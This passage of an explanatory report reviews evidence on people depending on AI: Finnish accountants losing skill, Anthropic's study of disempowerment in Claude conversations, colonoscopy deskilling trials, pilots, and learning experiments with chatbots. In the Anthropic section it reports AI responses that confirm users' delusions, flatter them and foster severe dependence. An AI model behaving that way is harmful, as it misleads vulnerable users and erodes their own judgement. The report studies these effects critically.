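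*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews to describe more fully how the accountants got into this position. The program never seemed to make a mistake, and the tax office asked fewer questions than before. When the tax office did ask something, one accountant pasted in the program's ready-made reply. The accountants rarely opened the feature that explained the calculations, and one of them tuned out during training, thinking the program would handle any change in the law. The accountants were legally responsible for the reports throughout.

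Each of these habits was reasonable because the program worked so well. Together they formed a loop in which people practised less, found the task harder to understand, and so had more reason to leave it to the program. The researchers borrow a model from management theory in which a quick remedy weakens the lasting one, as when a tired person drinks coffee instead of sleeping properly and comes to need more coffee.

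The accountants recovered by working backwards from the program's old reports to rebuild the calculations in Excel, writing manuals for each other and taking courses. For the hardest cases, they paid for advice from the company that had sold them the program. They had been dependent by the withdrawal test, but they could make up for the loss because the rules were written down and someone outside the firm still understood them. The colleague responsible for keeping up with the rules had left soon after the decision to drop the program. Their manager saw some benefit in having to understand the work again, but still wanted it automated because profit margins were thin.

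This study is small for the weight people put on it. Only three interviewees in the 2018 paper had used both systems, and one of the two accountants among them had never done the work by hand, so she had no skill to lose. The researchers relied on what people remembered and did not test anyone's skills. The 2018 paper describes more than a decade of use, a figure Lenharo (2026) repeats in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, but the 2023 paper dates the program's use from 2008 to 2015. If seven years is right, the accountants lost their knowledge faster than most retellings imply.

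### People who say they cannot do without a chatbot

The largest body of evidence on individual chatbot users comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A small model screened out irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, and then a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest from "none" to "severe" and summarised the patterns.

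The researchers were looking for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has it if it could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or with actions that do not fit their values. They also graded conditions that might make such harm more likely, including dependence on the AI and a tendency to treat it as an authority. Anthropic gives these rates for the severe grade:

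| What the model looked for | An example of the severe grade | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user trusts only Claude on right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Dependence | The user cannot get through the day without Claude | 1 in 2,500 |
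| Treating the AI as an authority | The user submits to Claude's wisdom completely | 1 in 3,900 |

These rates are small, but on a service with 100 million conversations a day, the volume the researchers use for illustration, a rate of 1 in 2,500 would mean 40,000 conversations a day with signs of severe dependence. The most dependent users asked Claude about nearly everything, including whether to shower or eat first. Many worried about message limits, which temporarily cut off access. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user seemed to have no working support from other people.

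Users who treated Claude as an authority most often cast it as an expert or mentor. Some went much further, calling it "Master", asking its permission for everyday decisions and saying that it knew better than they did. In the second most common pattern, users instead made Claude call *them* master. The grading model had flagged those conversations by mistake, and some of the others were role-play, so the table probably overstates how common sincere submission is.

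Health was one of the riskier subjects. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in roughly 5% of conversations about healthcare and wellness, while Anthropic puts the rate for education and career below 1%. The low rate for education is not very reassuring about AI tutors, because the grades for disempowerment potential mainly measure flattery, moral verdicts and personal decisions. If a pupil had Claude do all her algebra homework, her conversations could still be graded as having no disempowerment potential.

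Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers cannot say why, but different people may have been leaving ratings.

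Claude was grading its own company's product. Its grades were within one of the human grader's in over 95% of cases, but that is a lenient test on a four-grade scale. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not follow anyone over time. They did not test how people managed without Claude, and people might overstate how much they need it or never mention needing it. The study is better evidence about how people talk to a chatbot than about what would happen if they lost it.

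### Hardwig's case for depending on experts

Sharma and colleagues do not think deferring to others is bad in itself. They point out that children defer to their parents and that it is normal to treat doctors as authorities. They also do not count every lost skill as a harm, such as when someone can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. If everyone already depends on doctors and teachers, it isn't obvious why depending on an AI doctor or AI tutor should be worse.

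In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig made the classic argument that such dependence is rational. He notes that he believes countless things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could look into any one of these beliefs, but he doesn't have time to look into them all. Instead, he relies on having good reason to think that *someone else* has good reasons for them. A patient may be unable to do the research behind a diagnosis, judge its quality or even understand it, and may still be right to believe the doctor.

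Hardwig argues that if beliefs held on an expert's authority were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each of them could check a smaller share of what was known. People who insisted on thinking everything through for themselves would have cruder and less reliable beliefs. A patient cannot avoid relying on experts by checking up on the doctor, since that means asking other doctors. Hardwig concludes that a layperson who acknowledges someone as an expert cannot normally refuse to defer, and that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

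Experts rely on others too. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. No single person could have done the experiment, so either people can know things without having the evidence or only the group knows the result.

Hardwig's argument is strong, and it applies readily to machines. If an AI system diagnoses hard cases better than physicians do, as Microsoft's did in simulations, a patient who insists on a physician's unaided opinion is choosing the lesser expert. The argument also refutes the idea that dependence is shameful or always a mistake. But Hardwig was defending trust in what experts believe. He did not claim that every way of supplying expertise is equally safe to depend on, and his argument has conditions that AI may not always meet.

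### What might be different about AI

A patient can trust a doctor who trusts a cardiologist who trusts a research team, but Hardwig insists that someone at the end of this chain of trust must have the evidence. For most medical questions today, the chain behind an AI's answer still ends with the people who ran the trials and wrote the guidelines. The chain would become less reliable if doctors came to rely on AI summaries of the evidence so much that they could no longer judge it themselves.

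That is a reason to treat professionals' dependence as more serious than patients'. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, argues that thinking for oneself is still an appropriate ideal for experts, even if other people do well to defer to them. Hardwig's account of bias also supports this view. He allows a layperson to refuse to defer when an expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. He thinks such bias matters less among fellow experts, because they can test each other's arguments and detect it. Doctors can do the same for patients only if they can still judge a chatbot's advice. Otherwise they are no better placed than a layperson to detect bias, though they can still prescribe.

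AI also concentrates supply. A failure at OpenEvidence could affect most American physicians at once, and one at xAI could affect many of El Salvador's state schools, whereas a doctor who retires leaves a gap in only one practice. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that essential institutions that share models or infrastructure may fail at the same time. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how likely this is.

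Market share alone doesn't determine whether users are dependent, however. A doctor who lost access to OpenEvidence could ask another chatbot the same question within a minute, which is far easier than replacing a hospital's record system. But the alternative might not be fully independent, because products with different names can run on the same model or in the same data centre. Estonia's school app, for example, is built on ChatGPT, so a fault at OpenAI might take down both.

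Even when an AI system is running normally, its users share its mistakes. Suppose three doctors each miss a certain disease one time in ten, for unrelated reasons. All three will miss it only one time in a thousand, so second opinions are worth having. If all three follow the same chatbot, and it misses the disease one time in ten, the second and third opinions add nothing.

Real doctors are less independent than this, because they learn from the same textbooks and find the same cases difficult. In the Spanish experiment with simulated patients, doctors often reached the AI's wrong diagnosis without having seen it. A supplier can also correct a shared error for everyone at once, while changing the habits of a million doctors can take years. But someone has to notice the error first, and that is harder when everyone a patient might ask gets the same answer.

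Finally, an AI company can raise its prices, retire a model or change how it answers without asking the people who have built their work around it. OpenEvidence, for example, has no obligation to stay free for doctors. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained. Human professionals can also raise their fees or retire, but they don't all do so at once, and licensing bodies and professional duties limit how they can treat the people who depend on them.

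None of these differences is fixed. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people who delegate a task still control it as long as they keep the right to decide, can replace the system and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. A hospital or a school ministry can write a notice period for changes into its contract, keep a second supplier and have staff work without the system on some days. The last measure has the biggest drawback, because it gives up some of the time the AI was meant to save, but only it would have shown the Finnish accountants what they had forgotten.

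## Whether working doctors lose skill

The Finnish accountants unsurprisingly forgot how to do a task they had stopped doing altogether. Most doctors who use AI still do the task themselves with some help, so it is less obvious that they would lose skill. The best data on doctors' unaided work before and after they start using AI come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths.

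Endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, have a standard score called the adenoma detection rate (ADR). It is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with a high ADR are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI products for colonoscopy draw a box around anything on the live video that looks like a growth, but the doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove.

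### How a practised skill could fade

People get worse at things they practise less. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026), a paper on the philosophy of medicine, describes how doctors who hand over a task lose the repetition and correction that kept them good at it. The loss should be slow and would take time to reverse.

Doctors could also keep the skill but use it less carefully. If software usually points out growths, an endoscopist may start waiting for it to mark them instead of searching the whole picture. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when the AI was on. A habit of waiting could form within weeks and carry over to days without AI, but it might also fade soon after the AI is removed.

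A doctor's job can also change from doing the work to supervising software. Germenis describes a fear that doctors will end up mainly approving the software's conclusions, which would give them little practice at reaching their own. This concern applies more to chatbots that propose a diagnosis than to software that draws a box on a video.

### Two colonoscopy studies with different answers

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. Each endoscopist had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was nearly 28 years. Once the AI was introduced, the centres used it on some days and not on others. The study compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those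 from the three months after. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The ADR fell at all four centres, and only four of the doctors improved. But the doctors found as many advanced adenomas (the ones most likely to become cancer) as before.

The patients also changed. On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the AI arrived, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres gave the free slots to people on the waiting list for diagnostic colonoscopies. They did 1,382 of these in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The later unaided group included more men, which should have raised the ADR, but was slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The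 researchers had no record of withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel on the way out, so they could not adjust for it. Zhou considers this an important gap, since doctors who hurry find fewer adenomas with or without AI.

The colonoscopies done with AI give a further reason for doubt. Their ADR was 25.3%, also below the old unaided rate, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Either the doctors had slackened more than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. In the second case, the true loss of skill is smaller than 6 points. ADR also fell most at the two centres where it started highest, as you would expect if they had just had an unusually good few months.

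Three months is very little time to forget a skill practised for 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues nearly say this when they argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would not have drifted much in so short a period for reasons other than AI. The doctors also kept practising, doing almost half of the later colonoscopies without AI. If the fall is real, it probably has more to do with reduced vigilance than with lack of practice.

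*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such fall in Norway. Yuichi Mori, of the University of Oslo, worked on both studies. Thirteen endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) measuring 5 mm or more.

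The experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after losing it. The less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% and then 36.3%. Their higher rate in the last phase may not mean they learned from the AI, because three doctors with below-average detection rates did very few colonoscopies in that phase. Once the researchers allowed for who did each colonoscopy, the difference between the first and last phases almost vanished.

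| | Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | Pedersen and colleagues, Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Looked back at records | Planned in advance |
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 experienced |
| Unaided colonoscopies | 795 before AI, 648 after it arrived | 1,753 before AI, 1,521 after its removal |
| Finding that counted | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, sized by eye |
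| Later unaided work | In the same months as work with AI | After the AI had gone |
| Detection without AI | 28.4%, then 22.4% | 29.7%, then 30.0% |

The results conflict less than the headlines suggest. Pedersen and colleagues planned enough colonoscopies to detect a change of 5 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a true rate after AI of about 23% to 31%. A loss of 2 to 5 percentage points would fit both studies.

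Pedersen and colleagues think timing explains much of the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up, so the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. This fits the idea that reduced vigilance is the problem.

The choice of measure could also matter. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so the adenomas they missed were probably mostly small, and the Norwegian measure excludes anything under 5 mm. AI also did not improve the experienced Norwegians' detection, perhaps because they paid it little attention. If so, they had no reason to stop looking for themselves.

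A third study casts some doubt on the timing explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so colonoscopies with and without AI took place during the same period, as in Poland. It covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 endoscopists over three years. Unaided detection did not decline. It kept improving among doctors who started with an ADR of at least 25% and did not change significantly among the rest.

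The study covered only one centre, though, and over three years ordinary improvement could hide a small loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial about the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team. The editorial also wrongly states that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors; the Polish study included no such doctors.

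The evidence from colonoscopy therefore points to a modest loss of vigilance at most, and there is no good evidence yet of a lasting loss of skill. Press coverage has been gloomier. Lenharo's news report, which appeared two weeks after the Norwegian trial, described the Polish result but didn't mention the trial. In a published exchange with van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), Budzyń and two co-authors called their Polish study hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

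### What doctors gain while the AI is on

Even a real loss of unaided skill could be worth accepting if AI helps enough when it is available. The strongest evidence that it helps comes from MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial in which radiologists using AI found over a quarter more cancers than those doing the standard two readings. The AI marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram for risk. A second radiologist read only the mammograms with the highest scores, which cut the number of readings by 44%.

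Extra detections are less valuable if most are tumours that would never have caused trouble. One check is to count interval cancers, which surface between screening rounds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's results. As Sánchez summarises them, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results rule out a large increase. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and healthy women were no more likely to get a false alarm with AI. The trial did not measure deaths.

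MASAI did not test the radiologists without AI either, so it cannot show whether they lost skill. It may even have reduced their practice by cutting the number of readings. The benefit may also depend on Sweden's use of two readers per mammogram. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, a study of about 46,000 women found no significant benefit from an AI product, according to AuntMinnie.

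The benefit of AI in colonoscopy varies a great deal. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Repici and colleagues with 685 patients, in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate (ADR) from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the extra adenomas were smaller than 10 mm. Zhou reports an ADR of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it across 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients.

Gains in ordinary practice tend to be smaller. The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) gave AI devices to 42 randomly chosen facilities and compared them with 97 others. GI & Hepatology News reported in *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (2026) that the ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the rest. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, a study of about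 17,600 colonoscopies, found that the ADR was only 2 points higher with AI and that detection of advanced adenomas did not improve. Zhou's hospital, Stanford, tried AI for three months, saw no gain and stopped using it.

Finding more adenomas is useful only if it prevents cancer. HMP Global Learning Network reports a conference study in which 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. AI may not be the cause, since other things about colonoscopy may also have changed between the two eras. In 2025, the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against AI because the evidence on long-term outcomes was so uncertain.

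### How often AI would have to be missing

Suppose AI raises a doctor's adenoma detection rate (ADR) by *g* points when it is on, but using it lowers the doctor's unaided ADR by *l* points. If the doctor does a share *s* of colonoscopies without AI, the average change in ADR is roughly *g*(1 − *s*) − *ls*. The lost skill therefore outweighs the gain when *s* is greater than *g* / (*g* + *l*).

In the trial by Repici and colleagues, *g* was 14.4 points. If *l* is the 6 points from Poland, then *s* is 14.4 / 20.4, or 71%. The AI would have to be missing for seven colonoscopies in ten before patients as a group were worse off. Smaller gains lower the threshold:

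| Where the gain comes from | Gain in ADR (points) | Share of colonoscopies without AI at which loss cancels gain |
|---|---|---|
| Trial by Repici and colleagues | 14.4 | 71% |
| 44 trials combined | 8.0 | 57% |
| VA, allowing for the change at other facilities | 4.9 | 45% |
| Polish centres | −3.1 | No such share |

The last row compares the Polish centres' 25.3% with AI to their 28.4% before it. On those figures, patients would have been worse off even if the AI had always been available. But the change in patients casts doubt on this comparison, as it does on the 6-point fall.

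These figures are only illustrative, because they combine a loss in one group of patients with gains in others, who had different doctors and sometimes different products. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the gains measured in trials are too high. Doctors who use AI for some patients in a trial may search less carefully in the unaided group, which would make the AI look better by comparison. If the unaided group's 40.4% in the trial by Repici and colleagues was 6 points too low for this reason, the true gain would be 8.4 points, and the threshold would fall from 71% to 58%. Zhou thinks this theory is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's unaided group had used AI before.

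A hospital whose AI fails for a few days a year is far from most of these thresholds, but a doctor who splits the week between a hospital with AI and a clinic without it could be close to some of them. An average over all patients would also not show that the clinic's patients bear the loss, since they would get a less careful search and none of the AI's benefit.

### What happened to pilots

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and co-authors cited a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, in which 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer take-offs and landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. The study compared different pilots rather than following the same pilots over time, but it suggests that recent practice matters even for professionals with thousands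 of flying hours.

Casner and colleagues studied which of a pilot's skills fade in 2014 by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still handle the aircraft and scan the instruments, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying.

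If doctors are like pilots, they may keep the skill of spotting a growth on a screen longer than the skill of reasoning towards a diagnosis. That would be worrying, because chatbots help with reasoning. The Polish study is the only one Sánchez appraises that measured unaided skill after AI use. The colonoscopy results, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about a doctor who has asked OpenEvidence about every difficult patient for three years.

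The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, warned in 2013 that continuous use of automated flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover quickly when something goes wrong. It encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, on ordinary flights as well as in training. Airline pilots must also regularly prove their skills in a simulator, while few doctors face anything similar once they have qualified.

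### Skills that nobody misses

Losing some skills does little harm. At a *Newsweek* conference in 2026, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, recalled worrying about how younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would handle complications, since they did not know how to open an abdomen. Over the next 15 to 20 years, he said, the technology improved until surgeons could treat many of those complications without opening the patient (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*).

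Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, using the example of calculators, which they say freed mathematicians to work on harder problems. They expect doctors to move towards complex procedures, talking with patients and checking AI systems. They also argue that loss of skill becomes a legitimate concern only once AI does a whole task by itself. The Polish result, if it holds up, contradicts that, because those endoscopists were still doing the whole task. Van de Sande and colleagues are also fairly relaxed about doctors' skills shifting. An endoscopist who leaves some of the watching to AI, for example, might put more effort into exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They consider this shift safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or misleading.

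Chehade's example is persuasive because the new technology took over the emergencies as well as the routine work. However, it is a surgeon's recollection rather than a study, and surgeons do still switch from keyhole to open surgery in some operations. AI systems have not yet taken over emergencies in this way. When one misses a growth, it gives no sign of the error, and when it breaks down, it can't do the job another way. At the same conference, Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health in North Carolina, said of current practice, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable."

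Skill loss matters more when the work can't wait. If a hospital loses its colonoscopy AI, it can postpone most of the appointments for a week, so doctors' fading skill would do patients little harm. Stroke patients need treatment even when the system used to spot strokes is down. The case for preserving unaided skill is therefore strongest in emergency medicine, which is also where doctors ask OpenEvidence the largest share of questions from outside their own field.

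### What clinicians fear and what hospitals do about it

Lenharo reports that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in an American survey published in June 2026 were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Doctors who have used a particular tool seem less worried. Among 124 endoscopists in the VA study, 78% liked using the AI and only a quarter worried about relying on it too much. The surveys asked different questions, and worrying about losing skills doesn't mean that a doctor has lost any.

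Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, reports that Banner Health, an American hospital group, reviews every AI tool before trainees can use it. However, Mori told Lenharo that there is no established solution to deskilling yet.

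Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals schedule regular work or simulation with the AI switched off, much as pilots practice flying by hand. This would probably help with skills that fade from lack of practice. But the Polish doctors already did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If they had become less vigilant, doing more colonoscopies without AI would not have solved the problem.

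Switching AI off also means that doctors miss more adenomas. If AI raises the ADR by 14.4 points and a hospital turns it off for one colonoscopy in ten, about 14 in every 1,000 patients will have an adenoma that the doctor misses but would have found with AI. With the VA's smaller gain, the number is about 5.

Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. Doctors would then at least know if they were slipping, and people tend to look harder when they know they are being measured. Stanford already tracks each endoscopist's detection rate and withdrawal time, and takes steps to help those with low rates. But if a doctor does 100 unaided colonoscopies a year, their ADR could easily change by 6 points through luck alone, so a hospital would have to pool results from many doctors, or wait years, to notice a fall as large as the one in Poland.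 Simulators would avoid this problem and spare patients the risks of practice, provided that finding growths in recorded video is a fair test of finding them in a person.

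## Whether students and trainees fail to acquire skill

The Polish and Norwegian endoscopists could all find growths before they used AI, so researchers could compare their later work with their earlier work. A 15-year-old who does all her algebra with a chatbot has no earlier unaided work to compare with. If she can't solve an equation at 18, she will have failed to learn the skill rather than lost it.

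*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a paper on how clinicians and AI systems work together, credits Berzin and Topol with describing two risks besides deskilling. *Never-skilling* is the failure to develop an ability because AI did the mental work that would have built it. *Mis-skilling* is learning a wrong method or belief from a faulty AI answer. The term never-skilling comes mostly from medicine, but it applies equally to schools.

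Never-skilling is probably harder to undo than deskilling. It is also harder to notice because nobody's score falls, so a school can detect it only by comparing its pupils with similar pupils who learned without AI. Few such pupils may soon be left in a country like Estonia, where most high-school pupils already use language models every week.

Experienced people can fail to acquire skills too. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a doctor's expertise is uneven, so someone with decades of practice can still meet a condition she barely knows. If she asks a chatbot about it every time, she may never learn it. This could be common, because clinicians ask OpenEvidence many questions from outside their own fields.

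### Why effort and error matter

Psychologists distinguish *performance*, how well people do while they practise, from *learning*, what they can still do later and under different conditions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) explains that the two can move in opposite directions. Practice that feels harder, such as recalling a fact instead of looking it up, often makes people do worse during the session but better a month later. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call such obstacles "desirable difficulties".

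One reason is that AI makes it easy to skip the effort of learning. *A Preliminary Set of Principles to Support Learning*, a paper by science educators, describes learners as rebuilding knowledge for themselves rather than receiving it intact from a teacher. Suppose a pupil gets an equation wrong because she forgot to change a sign. If she looks for the mistake herself, she learns where such mistakes tend to occur. If a chatbot gives her the solution, her work looks better but she learns less. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Lenharo that people in this position are "basically borrowing skills from the AI".

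But difficulty isn't valuable in itself. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues, in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback on their work. Students who were told directly what to change had nearly three times the odds of revising their work as students who were given only questions to reflect on, and a mixture of the two worked better than either. Students can revise their work without learning from it, but a beginner who doesn't know what to do with a question won't learn much from it either.

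### Experiments in which AI help lowered later scores

The best-known trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), tested nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. It lasted four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some classes practised with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints written by teachers, and some without AI. All the classes then took a test without help.

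KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17% lower on the test. Pupils with the hint-giving tutor solved 127% more practice problems than those without AI, but did no better on the test. These percentages are relative differences, not percentage points. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have overestimated how much both AI groups had learned compared with the pupils without AI.

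The hint-giving tutor therefore avoided the harm but produced no measurable benefit. The trial also can't show that hints alone made the difference, because the researchers had given the tutor correct solutions, while the plain chatbot got about half of the problems wrong. Some pupils may have learned bad methods from the plain chatbot. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so that part of the harm has probably shrunk, though copying answers is just as tempting as it was.

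Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, kept their AI from giving wrong answers by supplying it with the solution to every problem. They ran three experiments on a total of 1,222 American adults, recruited online. In the first two, participants worked through fraction problems, and half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the third, they answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. In all three, the researchers removed the AI without warning before the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem and faced no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

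| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after the AI had gone (AI group, control group) | Skipped after the AI had gone (AI group, control group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| 2: fractions | 585 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% |
| 3: reading | 168 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

The first experiment has a serious flaw. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could reach three by copying the AI's answers. Together with a check for inattentive participants, this rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group. The AI group therefore kept weak participants like those removed from the control group. If everyone removed had gone on to solve none of the last three problems, both groups would have averaged about 55%.

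In the second experiment, everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded those who got all three wrong. The two groups then lost similar shares of their participants, 12% and 13%. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, which is the more credible estimate for fractions. That gap is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap in skipped problems might be.

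Participants in the second experiment also reported how they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group. The answer and hint groups had done about equally well on the first three problems, but the later difference between them could still come largely from who chose to ask for answers, rather than from the effect of doing so. The 37 people who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%, even though these two groups had almost the same experience, so much of that difference must come from who chose to ignore the AI.

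These experiments may also not have measured skill. The participants had learned fractions years earlier, and ten minutes with a chatbot can't have erased that knowledge. The control group had more of a warm-up, and people who have just lost a helper may not feel like trying, especially when their pay doesn't depend on it. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people think a problem should take, so working alone feels like more of a chore. They tested people immediately and don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day. A reluctance to try that built up over years of school could well produce never-skilling, but nobody has shown that it builds up.

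*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 software engineers learning to use an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code). More than half had at least seven years' experience. The researchers gave them two tasks that used the library and told them to work as fast as possible. Half of the engineers had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

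The engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for those who had not. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, the skill someone checking an AI's code needs most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

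The researchers also watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How engineers used the AI | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code until they understood it | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 39% | 19.5 |
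| Began by themselves, then handed over more and more | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 24% | 31 |

The 26 engineers were spread over six groups, so each average comes from only a few people, who also chose their own way of working. Still, the top row counts against the simple rule that hints help learning and answers harm it, because those engineers got the answer first and did their thinking afterwards. The engineers in the bottom row were the slowest and learned the least, so they evidently put their effort into something other than understanding the code.

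### Experiments in which learners did better with AI

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite with an ordinary chatbot without guardrails. In the experiment, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some were allowed to use ChatGPT, and about 70% of those did. Everyone then took a short test without help, and another a week later.

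Students with access to AI averaged 63.5% on the first test, compared with 56.3% for those without it. A week later, the averages were 53.9% and 50.0%. The AI group also wrote somewhat better essays at the second session, when nobody had AI. They reported spending less of their study time writing and more reading and searching, and said they enjoyed it more.

Most AI users had asked ChatGPT to explain things. About 9% had mainly used it to write for them, and their essays were better than the control group's on the day but not a week later. This fits the other experiments, but that 9% was probably fewer than ten students.

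The instructions may explain why these students gained and Shen and Tamkin's engineers did not. The students knew that they would be tested and that their pay depended on their results, and using AI couldn't let them leave much earlier. The engineers were trying to finish quickly, and Liu and colleagues' participants earned nothing extra for a right answer. Homework is often more like the engineers' task, because a pupil who finishes early can do something else.

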